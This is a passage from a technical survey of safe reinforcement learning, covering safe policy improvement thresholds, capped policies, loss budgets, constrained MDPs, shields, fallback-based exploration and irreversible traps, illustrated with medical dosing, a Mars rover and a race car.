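The number of records required is inversely proportional to the square of the margin ζ, so halving the permitted loss quadruples it. Suppose a small problem has 10 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and a maximum return of 1. To keep the loss to 0.1 with 95 percent confidence, SPIBB needs about 18 million records of an action in a given state before it may change how often it takes that action. The margin of 0.1 contributes a factor of 100 to this number, and the discount factor contributes a factor of 400, because small errors in the estimated transition probabilities accumulate over many steps.

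Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, proved that fewer records are enough. The factor 2^S appears because the original proof estimates the probabilities of all possible next states together. The new proof breaks each transition into a series of yes-or-no questions, starting with whether the patient moved to the first state and, if not, whether they moved to the second. Each question has only two possible answers, which makes the error easier to bound. The algorithm stays the same. The table shows the thresholds for the small problem and for one as large as the givinostat problem, with the other settings unchanged.

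| | 10 states, 4 actions | 487 states, 7 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Laroche and colleagues | 18 million | 447 million |
| Wienhöft and colleagues | 16 million | 27 million |

A second bound in the same paper lowers these numbers to about 11 million and 22 million. This is a large reduction when there are many states, but no hospital will ever have 11 million records of one dose in one kind of patient. Wienhöft and colleagues call such thresholds infeasible in practice.

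Researchers therefore choose the threshold by experiment. Laroche and colleagues mostly used values from 5 to 20. In the small problem, the theorem with a threshold of 20 allows a loss of about 96 minus the estimated improvement, although the return cannot exceed 1. The theorem still holds, but its bound is too loose to be useful, so the evidence that SPIBB is safe comes from the simulations. A threshold of 20 may not work on a different problem.

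Knowledge about the problem can reduce the data needed. On an icy surface, for instance, the chance of slipping may be unknown but the same everywhere. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) pool the records of all states and actions that share the same unknown probabilities in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*. If ten states respond identically to an action and each has 30 records of it, pooling gives each state 300 records, enough to meet a threshold of 200. In two of the test problems, pooling reduced the data required by more than a factor of 100. The researchers also delete actions whose best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of another action, which requires no data.

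Even a hundredfold saving would only reduce 16 million records to 160,000. Engelen and colleagues also used fixed thresholds of 200 and 1,000, which permitted losses of about 41 and 19 points respectively in a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors. Pooling made some of the worst runs worse because one unlucky estimate affects many states at once, though a higher threshold reduced this problem. Pooling also depends on the designer being right about which patients respond alike.

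### Capping the difference from a safe policy

SPIBB looks at the records one state at a time. *Conformal Policy Control* instead uses a single number, β, to control how far any trained policy may depart from a safe one. The method caps each action's probability at β times its probability under the safe policy, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

π_β(a | s) ∝ min( π_new(a | s), β · π_safe(a | s) )

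Here is an invented example with three treatments and a cap of 2.

| | Safe policy | New policy | After the cap | After rescaling | Rate of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| B | 25% | 30% | 30% | 60% | 4% |
| C | 5% | 60% | 10% | 20% | 20% |

The safe policy harms 3.4 percent of patients, the new one would harm 13.4 percent, and the capped policy harms 6.8 percent. If the hospital tolerates harm to 7 percent of patients, a cap of 2 is close to the highest it can allow.

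To run the capped policy, the system draws a treatment from the new policy and either accepts it or rejects it and draws again. In the example, it accepts every A and B but only one C in six. This procedure, called rejection sampling, produces exactly the rescaled percentages. It doesn't require adding up the probabilities of all possible actions, which would be impossible for a language model because it can produce too many different texts. The user can change the risk limit without retraining either policy.

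In practice, the rates of harm are unknown, so the method estimates them from records of the safe policy. It reweights these records by importance sampling and adds an allowance in case the next outcome is the worst possible. It starts with a very low cap, which reproduces the safe policy, and raises it step by step until the estimated risk exceeds the limit. It then uses the last cap that stayed within the limit. Starting with a high cap and lowering it until one looked safe would favour caps whose risk was underestimated by chance.

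The guarantee is that the expected harm is at most

r + max(r, B − r) · ε

where r is the user's limit, B is the greatest possible harm, and ε measures how much the chosen cap would change, relative to its size, if one record were replaced. With r = 0.07, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the true limit is about 0.089. This is an average over all the sets of records that the hospital might have collected, so a hospital with misleading records may exceed it. A Seldonian algorithm makes a stronger promise, because it limits the probability of returning any policy that is too harmful. The proof also assumes exact weights, while the practical algorithm approximates them.

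The first of the paper's three experiments tests a related method for choosing a threshold and does not involve controlling a policy. The method removed doubtful claims from a language model's answers to medical questions. It kept the share of false claims at or below the chosen limit and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives did.

The second experiment tested policy control itself, on a program that chose which data to learn from next. The researchers used data on robot arms, aircraft wings and healthcare use, and marked some choices as forbidden. The method kept forbidden choices at about the 20 percent limit, and in some cases the program's predictions were more accurate than without the restriction.

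In the third experiment, a small language model proposed sequences of symbols in a task modeled on protein design. Without control, the share that broke the task's rules rose to over 80 percent. The method kept this share near the chosen limit. Limits above 60 percent gave slightly better results than no control, because the model wasted fewer attempts. Such a high limit makes sense when a failure wastes one laboratory test, but not when it harms a patient.

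The new policy can never take an action that the safe policy never takes, as in *SPoRt*, which uses a similar cap. The method also assumes that the environment does not change, which may be false when people react to the system. For example, pedestrians may walk differently once a self-driving car drives more assertively. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates and Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) adds a margin for this reaction at each update. Suppose that under the current plan, 95 percent of pedestrians stay within 1.2 metres of their predicted path, and that the next plan could shift their movements by at most 0.3 metres. The car then stays at least 1.5 metres from each predicted path. The guarantee covers the new plan before its first use, as long as the designer's upper limit on how strongly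 pedestrians react is correct.

### A budget for losses

A learning system replaces its policy many times, and both parts of the guarantee weaken with each replacement. If each new policy may be worse than the last by 0.1, ten replacements may lower performance by 1.0 in total. The failure probabilities also add up, but this is fairly easy to fix. For 20 replacements, a user can give each test a δ of 0.0025 instead of 0.05, which by Hoeffding's inequality takes about twice as many records per test.

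One way to limit the accumulated loss is to set a budget for it. Wu and colleagues proposed this in *Conservative Bandits* (2016) for problems with a single decision, and Garcelon and colleagues extended it to problems with many steps in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020). After any number of episodes t, the total return of the policies used so far must be, with high probability, at least

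(1 − α) · t · ρ(baseline)

where α is now the fraction of the baseline's total that the system may lose. Before each episode, the algorithm considers an optimistic choice. It uses that choice only if the total would still meet the requirement when every uncertain return is as low as the data allow. Otherwise it uses the baseline.

Suppose the baseline has a return of 0.60 and α is 0.10, so the system must average at least 0.54 per patient. Each patient on the baseline adds 0.06 to the budget. An untried treatment could have a return of zero, which would use up 0.54. The system must therefore treat nine patients with the baseline before it can try the new treatment once. As evidence accumulates, the lower limit on the new treatment's return rises and each further trial uses less of the budget. Once the lower limit passes 0.54, further trials don't use any of the budget.

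The requirement applies at every moment, so the system cannot lose heavily at first and make up for it later. But like a regret bound, it limits only the total loss, so the system can build up budget first and lose heavily later. After 1,000 patients on the baseline, the budget has grown to 60 points, enough to give 111 patients in a row a treatment that does nothing. A hospital could prevent this by letting unused budget expire, though the system would then learn more slowly.

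### Small losses that add up

An average can also hide a loss in one type of case. Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, study this problem in systems that improve by rewriting a language model's instructions, or prompt. One model proposes an edit, and a rule decides whether the new prompt replaces the old one. Many such systems accept any edit that raises the average score on a test. Hamm and Zhang divide the test into categories of task and accept an edit only if the average rises by a minimum margin and no category falls too far below a reference level:

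new score in category c ≥ reference level in c − tolerance

They consider three reference levels: the scores of the previous version, the first version and the best version so far.

Small losses can accumulate if each version is compared with the previous one. Suppose there are two categories, and the rule accepts an edit if neither category falls by more than 0.05 and the average rises by at least 0.01. An edit that lowers the first category by 0.05 and raises the second by 0.07 is accepted. After 14 such edits, the average has risen by 0.14, but the first category has fallen by 0.70. If each version were compared with the first one instead, the rule would accept the first edit and reject the second.

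Simulations showed the same effect. The researchers ran 500 series of 300 proposed edits in each of three artificial problems, and counted a category as lost if its score ever fell more than 0.2 below its starting value. When edits that helped one category often hurt another, 20 to 58 percent of the series lost a category if edits were compared only with the previous version. Under 1 percent did if edits were compared with either of the fixed references.

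They also tested five rules on a real language model, Qwen3-4B, which both performed the tasks and proposed the edits. The tasks fell into six categories, including sums, products and simple geometry, and the first prompt scored 0.39 on average. Each rule made 50 decisions in each of 15 runs.

| Condition for accepting an edit | Runs that lost a category | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Higher average on a reused test | 7 of 15 | 0.44 |
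| Higher average by a margin, on new test questions | 6 of 15 | 0.40 |
| As above, with no category far below the previous version | 0 of 15 | 0.34 |
| As above, with no category far below the first version | 0 of 15 | 0.37 |
| As above, with no category far below its best score | 0 of 15 | 0.34 |

The two rules that did not check categories lost a category in 13 of 30 runs, while the two with a fixed reference lost none in 30 runs. In one of those 13 runs, a single edit raised the average score from 0.39 to 0.61 but lowered the geometry score from 0.29 to 0.08. Later edits repaired the damage in all 13 runs, so an evaluation of only the final prompts would have missed it, but people who used the system in the meantime would have received the bad answers.

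The arithmetic and the simulations support using a fixed reference, but the language-model experiment does not show that it is better than using the previous version, because the system lost no category with either. With the previous version as the reference, the system accepted only about four edits per run, too few for losses of 0.05 to add up to 0.2.

Fixed references have drawbacks too. They reduced the gain here, and the best-score rule can stop progress because every improvement becomes a new minimum. *Conformal Policy Control* also uses a fixed reference, because it caps every later policy relative to the original safe one. It therefore restricts a later policy more tightly if that policy has moved far from the original, even if the versions in between performed well.

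Hamm and Zhang also prove a guarantee. With high probability, no category ever falls below its starting score by more than

tolerance + 2 · √( ln(2Km/δ) / 2n )

where K is the number of categories, m the number of versions compared at each decision and n the number of test questions per category. Over 50 decisions with 100 questions per category, as in the experiment, this comes to about 0.51 at 95 percent confidence. The guarantee would therefore permit a much greater loss than any the researchers were trying to prevent. Reducing it to 0.10 would take about 8,600 new questions per category for every decision. It also covers only what the test measures. If an edit removes one of two safeguards against the same error, no score changes and the rule has no reason to object.

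### Using the same test twice

With 8,600 new questions for each of 50 decisions, the system would need 430,000 questions per category. Reusing the same questions for every decision would reduce that number, but it can make the proposed edits' scores look too good, because the edits then depend on earlier results from the same test. Thomas and colleagues reused test records this way in their repeated rounds.

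Hamm and Zhang measured the effect with small tests that the system reused for 100 decisions. In one setup, the tests had ten questions per category and the model could see them while writing its edits. The final prompt's gain was 0.068 higher on the reused test than on a large independent one. When the model could not see the questions, the difference was still 0.046, because the system chose among many prompts by their scores on only 60 questions. With 40 questions per category, the difference was about 0.01 in both cases.

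Reuse is much less harmful if the test reveals only whether it accepted an edit, and no scores or questions. The model that proposes edits can then learn about the test only from the pattern of acceptances. If the test accepts at most k edits in T decisions, there are at most (T + 1)ᵏ such patterns, and a slightly wider margin can cover all of them at once. The quantity ln(2Km/δ) in the guarantee becomes

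k · ln(T + 1) + ln(2KmT/δ)

where δ now covers all the decisions together. For 50 decisions and at most five acceptances, about 24,000 questions per category are enough for the entire series, roughly one eighteenth of the number needed with new questions every time. Rejections do not count towards k, so a system can propose many bad edits without wearing out the test. After the fifth acceptance, it needs a new set of questions.

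Hospitals could apply the same principle to patient records by giving the test set to someone outside the development team, who would report only whether a policy passed. Developers would find this frustrating because they could not see why a policy had failed, and they would need separate records to find out.

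## Can a system explore without breaking safety constraints?

A policy can have a high return and still be dangerous. The givinostat policy that ended in severe toxicity earned 60 points more than the gentler one. Much of the research on safe exploration therefore sets a separate limit on harm instead of including it in the reward.

### A reward and a budget

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. It adds a cost c(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a budget d. A policy's cost C(π) is the expected sum of these costs in an episode, just as its return ρ(π) is the expected sum of rewards. The task is to

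maximise ρ(π) over all policies π with C(π) ≤ d

Suppose every givinostat cycle with severe toxicity has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.1. The policy that ends in toxicity has a cost of 1, so it is ruled out however many points it earns. Every patient with a toxic cycle has a cost of at least 1, so under any policy within the budget, at most 10 percent of patients can be expected to have a toxic cycle.

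Because the constraint applies to an average, it can allow solutions that are certain to harm some patients. If the two givinostat policies were the only options, the best solution would be to pick one patient in ten at random and use the toxic policy for that patient. The average return would be 606, compared with 600 for the gentler policy alone, and the average cost would be exactly 0.1, which satisfies the constraint.

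Constrained problems are also harder to solve. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, point out that a planner can no longer work backwards from the last step and take the best action in each state. Whether the policy can give a risky dose in one state without exceeding the budget depends on how much of the budget it uses in the others.

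### What it means to keep to the budget

Researchers use several standards for whether a learner has respected its constraint. The most lenient adds up the differences between cost and budget over all episodes:

(C(π₁) − d) + (C(π₂) − d) + … + (C(π_T) − d)

Episodes under budget then cancel out episodes over budget. If a learner alternates between policies with costs of 0 and 0.2, and the budget is 0.1, the total excess stays at zero even though every second patient faces twice the permitted risk. Yu and colleagues note that such oscillation happens in practice. A stricter measure adds up only the amounts over budget, which reach 50 after 1,000 patients in this example. The strictest of these standards requires C(πₖ) ≤ d in every episode.

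Even then, the constraint limits only the expected cost, so some patients will do worse. Another approach sets a limit that the system must respect at every step. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, give the example of a Mars rover, for which a single steep slope could end the mission. A limit on the average over many missions would therefore be of little use to its operators.

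A guarantee that the constraint is satisfied may also apply only to the policy at the end of training. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) distinguishes safe exploration from safe reinforcement learning in general because safe exploration requires every intermediate policy to be safe too.

### Penalties and small steps

The most common way to train a policy under a constraint is the Lagrangian method, which subtracts a penalty from the return and adjusts the size of the penalty during training. (Developers use it for language models too, for example in Safe RLHF.) The learner repeats two steps:

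improve π to raise ρ(π) − λ · (C(π) − d)

replace λ by λ + η · (C(π) − d), or by zero if that is negative

Here λ is the penalty per unit of cost and η controls how fast it changes. Suppose λ starts at zero, the budget is 25, η is 0.01 and the first policy has a cost of 60. The first update raises λ to 0.35. λ keeps rising until the cost falls to 25, by which time it may be far too high. If so, the policy becomes overcautious, λ falls and the cost climbs again.

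*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes these oscillations to the delay in adjusting the penalty and to sensitivity to the method's settings. Its variant, which borrows a technique from control engineering, reduced violations by up to 74 percent. But it still learns the right penalty by trial and error, and a penalty that starts at zero can rise only after the policy has exceeded its budget.

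The trained policy may not be safe either. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tested a popular Lagrangian method on a simulated car after one million and two million training steps. Over 1,200 test episodes, the violation rate was 20.8 percent.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) limits the size of each update instead. Using data from the current policy, it estimates how a change would affect both return and cost. It then makes the change that promises the highest return, provided that the estimated cost stays within budget and the new policy stays close to the old one. One version of the method provably satisfies the constraint after every update, but its steps are too small to be practical. The practical version takes larger steps and guarantees only that

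C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2κ) · γ · m / (1 − γ)²

where κ is the permitted distance between the two policies, γ is the discount factor, and m is the largest average change in long-run cost that the new policy's choices cause in any state. With κ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and m = 0.1, the new policy could exceed its budget by 140. Typical budgets in this field are around 25.

*Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) extends this approach to constraints at every step. Its practical version checks each update and shrinks it if approximation errors have pushed the estimated cost over the limit. When no update meets the constraints, it makes one that only reduces the cost. These corrections help, but they rely on cost estimates from data, so a robot that starts with no knowledge still has collisions while it learns to avoid them.

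### Benchmark results

OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019 to measure progress on this problem. In PointGoal1, one of its tasks, a simulated robot has to reach a series of goals on a floor with hazard zones and loose vases. Each step in a hazard zone adds 1 to the episode's cost, and hitting a vase also adds to it. Researchers now often use a successor, Safety Gymnasium. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a standard limit of 25 on the expected cost of an episode in Safety Gymnasium.

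*RECREG* (2026) proposes a shield, a component that blocks unsafe actions. It reports results for PointGoal1, averaged over five training runs.

| Method | Return | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint (DreamerV3) | 22.2 | 5.6 percent |
| Lagrangian penalty | 19.1 | 1.1 percent |
| Earlier shield (AMBS) | 16.7 | 0.4 percent |
| *RECREG* | 17.3 | 0.5 percent |

The penalty reduced violations by about 80 percent and the shields by more than 90 percent, but both also lowered the return. The difference between the two shields is too small to mean much, given how widely the runs varied. None of the methods eliminated violations. A violation rate of 0.5 percent would mean five unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode.

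The total safety cost also depends on how long training lasts. *SB-TRPO* (2025) trained its policies for 20 million steps, or about 20,000 episodes. A learner that kept exactly to a budget of 25 per episode could therefore accumulate a cost of 500,000 during training. This is harmless in a simulator, but a real robot would have spent hundreds of thousands of steps in hazard zones.

### Expanding a safe region

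A learner can avoid violations from the beginning if it starts in a region known to be safe and expands that region only where its data indicate that this is safe. SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, does this for single decisions such as the choice of a controller's settings. SafeOpt can switch directly to any setting it has certified as safe, but a rover has to drive through the places between its current location and the next. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) therefore extends the idea to Markov decision processes.

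Murali and colleagues use the same principle in a faster algorithm. The map is a grid, and every cell s has an unknown safety value g(s) that must be at least h. The rover takes noisy measurements and computes a lower confidence bound l(s′) for each cell s′ it knows to be safe. It also knows a number L, the most that the safety value can change per unit of distance. It may certify a new cell s if some safe cell s′ satisfies

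l(s′) − L · distance(s, s′) ≥ h

The proof is by induction. The initial cells are safe by assumption. The inductive step assumes that all the cells certified so far are safe and adds a new cell s. The true value of its neighbour s′ is at least l(s′), and the value can fall by at most L times the distance between s′ and s. The true value of s is therefore at least h, so the enlarged region is safe too. The argument holds for the whole run if all the confidence bounds hold, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ.

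The researchers tested the algorithm on real terrain data from Mars. The safety value was minus the tangent of the slope, and the limit was 29 degrees, so h was about −0.55. They set L to 0.08 per cell. Suppose the rover's current cell has a slope of 17 degrees, so ten measurements around it average about −0.30. With the paper's settings, the margin of error is 0.15, which gives a lower bound of −0.45. The next cell's value is then at least −0.53, which is above h, so the rover may certify it as safe. A cell twice as far away could have a value as low as −0.61, so the rover cannot certify it yet.

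If the current slope were 19 degrees instead of 17, the rover could not certify the next cell from here, although the limit is 29. More measurements would reduce the margin but not eliminate it, because the estimate averages measurements from neighbouring cells, which may have different slopes. Even with unlimited data, the rover could certify the next cell only from slopes of up to about 21.5 degrees.

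A safe cell can still be a trap, such as the floor of a crater that the rover cannot climb out of. The algorithm therefore also requires that the rover can reach the new cell from the old region and return through certified cells. The rover then drives to the cells with the greatest uncertainty at the edge of the region, and starts to maximise the reward once the uncertainty is small enough.

In the Mars test, the new algorithm caused no safety violations. An earlier algorithm based on Gaussian processes, which estimate unknown values and their uncertainty from nearby measurements, caused one. The new algorithm's exploration phase took 0.79 seconds of computing time, compared with 10.73 seconds for the earlier one, but the new algorithm generally needs more measurements.

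Yang and colleagues describe how such a region grows: a larger region provides more data, which makes the model more accurate, and a more accurate model allows a larger region. They prove that growth requires some continuity in the environment, because otherwise data from inside the region could not be used to predict anything outside it. Growth ends when the model cannot improve without data from outside the region and the region cannot expand without a better model. For example, the rover will never reach a safe plain if a band of steep ground lies in between.

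### Shields

A shield restricts the actions a learning algorithm can choose from, without changing the algorithm itself. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) use a shield that allows an action only if the system can still avoid all unsafe states from then on with at least a chosen probability. Computing this usually requires a model of everything relevant to safety, and they say it is generally unrealistic to assume one is available.

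They therefore build the model from old records, given lists of the unsafe states and the possible transitions. They use Hoeffding's inequality to compute an interval for each transition probability, dividing the failure probability equally among the intervals. The shield then uses the worst-case probabilities within those intervals.

A problem as large as the givinostat one, with about five possible next states for every action, has some 17,000 intervals. Suppose 2 percent of patients in one state had severe toxicity after a particular dose. With 100 records of that dose, the margin is 26 percentage points, so the shield has to allow for a risk as high as 28 percent. If it requires a 95 percent chance of avoiding toxicity, it blocks the dose until there are about 7,500 records, even if the patient would face no later risks. In four test problems, shields built this way prevented unsafe policies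 in most cases.

The shield accounts only for future risk, not for risks already taken. If it allowed a 5 percent risk of toxicity in each of twelve treatment cycles, a policy that took the full allowance every time would have a 46 percent chance of causing toxicity at some point. Galesloot and colleagues accept this to keep the computation manageable. A hospital that wants to limit risk over the entire treatment has to track how much of that limit the policy has already used.

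*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training behind a shield leads in the long run to the same performance as training under the safety constraint directly, provided the shield blocks only those actions after which safety is no longer certain. A policy that respects the constraint never needs those actions. Yang and colleagues note that, in practice, the rules people design for shields tend to be too strict, which leaves the system little room to improve.

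### SOOPER: switching to a fallback in time

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that keeps track of how much of its safety budget it has already used. SOOPER starts with a fallback policy, learned from a simulator or old data, that is safe but not very good. It also trains several neural networks to predict what happens after each action, and treats its model as uncertain where the networks disagree.

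At each step t, the learned policy proposes an action a. SOOPER takes this action only if

(cost so far) + γᵗ · Q(s, a) < d

and otherwise lets the fallback policy choose. The cost so far is discounted in the same way as future costs. Q(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking action a now and following the fallback policy from then on. It consists of the predicted costs and a penalty for the model's uncertainty at every step.

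Suppose a robot car has a budget of 5 and has accumulated a cost of 2 after ten steps, with γ = 0.99. The factor γᵗ is then 0.90. The learned policy proposes a familiar turn, for which the predicted cost is 1.8 and the uncertainty penalty 1.0. The total is 2 + 0.90 × 2.8 = 4.5, which is within the budget, so the car makes the turn. If the policy had instead proposed a short cut with a predicted cost of 1.5 and a penalty of 2.5, the total would have been 5.6 and the fallback policy would have taken over. More driving nearby might lower the penalty for the short cut to 1.2. The total would then be 4.4, and the car could try the short cut.

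This rule is safe because the system takes its own action only if following the fallback policy afterwards would keep the expected cost within the budget, so it can still switch at the next step. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The actual cost of a single episode may still exceed the budget. For example, a predicted cost of 1.8 could mean a 90% chance of no cost and a 10% chance of a collision with a cost of 18.

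The learned policy trains on episodes simulated in the model, where unsafe actions do no harm. A simulated episode ends as soon as the real system would have switched to the fallback policy. The learned policy then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the fallback policy would still have earned, so it learns to avoid the switch wherever it can earn more on its own. It also receives a bonus for visiting uncertain situations. The bonus matters for safety as well as reward, because the best policy may look unsafe until the system has more data.

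Many earlier methods first explored without regard to reward and guaranteed only that the final policy would be good. SOOPER also has a regret bound, under which the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. But the proof requires a very large uncertainty penalty. For a system with seven state variables, a noise level of 0.1, a discount factor of 0.99 and other constants of 1, the formula multiplies the uncertainty by about 3,600. A disagreement of 0.001 at a single step would then add 3.6 to the estimated cost, most of the car's budget. In the experiments, the researchers treated this multiplier as an adjustable setting.

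The researchers tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including walking robots and PointGoal1-style navigation. The fallback policies came from simulators with slightly wrong physics. SOOPER stayed within the cost budget throughout learning in all five tasks, and it performed about as well as or better than every other method that stayed within the budget. It also remained safe when the researchers added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that ranged from −1 to 1. The costs were averaged over 128 episodes, which is the right way to test a guarantee about expected cost but can hide individual episodes with high costs.

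The fallback policy affected how fast the system learned. In one navigation task, a fallback policy that only braked in dangerous situations kept the robot safe, but the robot learned more slowly than it did with one that could already find goals. Versions that had to learn the task from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around three tyres to a goal, making 60 control decisions per second. The cost of a collision depended on the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch added little. On average over five runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the fallback policy's reward and kept the cost within the budget throughout. In a second test, the fallback policy came from about ten minutes of recorded driving instead of a simulator, and SOOPER again improved on it within the budget.

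### Testing a policy in several possible worlds

SOOPER uses a single average model with a penalty for uncertainty. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that such penalties often make a system too cautious. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws M models consistent with prior knowledge and narrows them down as data arrive. Before each episode, it looks for the policy with the highest predicted return whose cost is within the budget, minus a small margin, in every model. For example, it rejects a policy if the car would avoid the tyres in 29 models but hit them in the thirtieth.

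It also encourages exploration by requiring each policy to visit situations with a minimum total uncertainty, rather than by adding a bonus to the reward. If the policy with the best predicted return already does this, the requirement changes nothing. Exploration stops once no safe policy can meet the requirement, because there is little left to learn. The final policy is then provably close to the best one the system could reach by safe steps.

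The safety proof works only if at least one of the sampled models is close to the real world. To ensure this with probability 1 − δ, the algorithm needs

M ≥ ln δ / ln( 1 − exp( −n · (B²/2 + φ) ) )

where n is the number of state variables, B limits how far the real world may differ from the initial model, and φ grows as the required closeness increases. With n = 2, B = 1, φ = 5 and δ = 0.05, it takes about 180,000 models. With seven state variables, as for the race car, it would take more than 10¹⁷. The researchers used 30 models in their small simulations and five neural networks for the car, and they say openly that the neural-network version does not inherit the proof.

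On the race car, SBSRL started from 25,000 recorded transitions and drove 75 episodes in each of three runs. Its average cost stayed below a budget of 15, which allowed minor contact with the tyres, and its reward rose above the initial policy's. A version that used only the average prediction of the five networks had higher costs during training. In simulation, SBSRL stayed within the budget in every task tested and earned more reward than SOOPER, a method whose paper shares four authors with SBSRL's.

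SBSRL and SOOPER check for safety at different times, which matters in practice. SBSRL commits to a policy before the episode starts, so a supervisor could inspect the predicted costs in all the models beforehand. SOOPER decides at each step whether to switch, so it can respond to bad luck during the episode.

### What zero violations cost

For problems whose states can be listed in a table, theorists have worked out how much reward a learner loses by staying within its cost budget in every episode. *DOPE* (Bura and colleagues, 2021) introduced one of the main algorithms. It follows a baseline policy known to be safe until the data are good enough to find another safe policy. From then on, it uses optimistic estimates of rewards and pessimistic estimates of costs. Yu and colleagues improved the algorithm with tighter cost estimates. They compare both versions with OptPess-LP, an earlier algorithm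 that also avoids violations, and OptCMDP, which does not.

| Algorithm | Regret after T episodes | Total violation |
|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | H²S√(AT) | H²S√(AT) |
| OptPess-LP | H³S√(SAT) / (d − d_b) | 0 |
| *DOPE* | H³S√(AT) / (d − d_b) | 0 |
| Yu and colleagues | H²·⁵S√(AT) / (d − d_b) | 0 |

As before, S, A and H are the numbers of states, actions and steps, and the table omits constants and logarithms. The total violation includes only episodes that go over budget. The baseline policy has cost d_b, and the regret depends on how much of the budget it leaves unused. If the baseline uses nearly all of the budget, the learner can hardly try anything else without exceeding it.

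These bounds are very loose for a problem of practical size. With 487 states, seven doses, twelve cycles, rewards between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.10 and a baseline cost of 0.05, even the best of the three regret bounds with zero violations exceeds the largest possible loss until the hospital has treated more than a trillion patients. In the worst case, any learner's regret is at least about H¹·⁵√(SAT), which is far smaller than these bounds.

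Researchers are still improving these results. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) limits both regret and violations without letting good episodes cancel out bad ones. The algorithm in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) plans with a slightly larger budget if small violations are acceptable, and with a slightly smaller one if they are not.

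*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) achieves zero violations even if the rewards change unpredictably from one episode to the next. It follows the safe policy with probability λ and a new policy otherwise, and chooses λ so that

λ · d_b + (1 − λ) · w ≤ d

where w is the highest cost that the new policy could plausibly have. In the example, an entirely unknown policy could cause toxicity in all twelve cycles, so w is 12. The system may then try it on only about one patient in 240. Once the data show that w is at most 0.2, it may use the policy for one patient in three, and once w falls to 0.1, for everyone.

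One patient in 240 could have twelve toxic cycles, and the algorithm would still have zero violations. The expected cost is within the budget only when calculated before the system randomly chooses a policy. Once it has chosen the new policy, the patient's risk may be far above the limit.

### A safe policy can still be a poor one

A constraint limits harm, but the user still does not know how well the next policy will perform. A robot that stops permanently would meet almost any safety budget. Suppose a hospital knows that each of two givinostat policies causes at most 0.1 toxic cycles per patient. One may earn 600 points and the other 200, and both would have the same safety guarantee. A valid optimality certificate for the second policy would have to be at least 400 points. The regret bounds of SOOPER and *DOPE* do not provide such a certificate for the next policy, because they limit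 the total loss over many episodes.

Policy certificates have the opposite weakness, since they bound the return and may miss harm that the reward function penalizes too little. The two could probably be combined. Costs add up over an episode just as rewards do, so ORLC's backward calculation would also work with costs in place of rewards and give an interval for C(π). A doctor could then see an upper limit on expected harm and a lower limit on expected benefit before each treatment. The two intervals would have to share the failure probability δ, which would make both slightly wider.

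## What must be known before learning starts?

The rover on Mars needs a starting area known to be safe, and SOOPER needs a fallback policy. No algorithm can do without such knowledge, because a learner that knows nothing about its environment cannot be both safe and successful. An example with two possible worlds proves this.

### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose a rover earns 0.5 points a day where it stands. Two unexplored routes, one to the left and one to the right, look exactly alike. One leads to a plain where the rover would earn 1 point a day from then on. The other ends in a crater, where the rover would earn nothing and be trapped forever. In world 1 the crater is on the left, and in world 2 it is on the right.

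Until the rover takes a route, it observes the same things in both worlds, so its probabilities of going left first (p) and right first (q) are the same in both. It ends up in the crater with probability p in world 1 and q in world 2. If its operators allow at most a 5 percent chance of this in either world, p + q can be at most 0.10. There is then at least a 90 percent chance that the rover stays where it is forever and earns half of what it could.

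Accepting more risk doesn't solve the problem. If both worlds are equally likely, a rover that has taken a route has an even chance of earning 1 point a day or nothing. That averages 0.5, the same as staying put. Every algorithm therefore averages 0.5 points a day over the two worlds, while the best policy earns 1, so no algorithm can have slowly growing regret in both.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call the version with only the two routes the "Heaven or Hell" problem. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a mathematical study of agents in unknown environments, had already concluded that no acting agent can have loss bounds like those for passive prediction, because a wrong action, unlike a wrong prediction, can change what happens next.

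Plaut and colleagues sort the ways around the problem into three groups: assuming that the learner can recover from every error, giving it prior knowledge, and letting it ask for help.

### Traps

The crater is a trap, since entering it loses all future rewards and no later action can recover them. Standard regret analysis limits how often a learner makes each kind of error, which limits the total loss only if a single error can lose a limited amount of reward. Resets ensure this. If rewards are at most 1 and every episode has H steps, an error loses at most H. Another common assumption is that the learner can get from any state to any other. If this takes at most D steps on average, an error loses at most about D.

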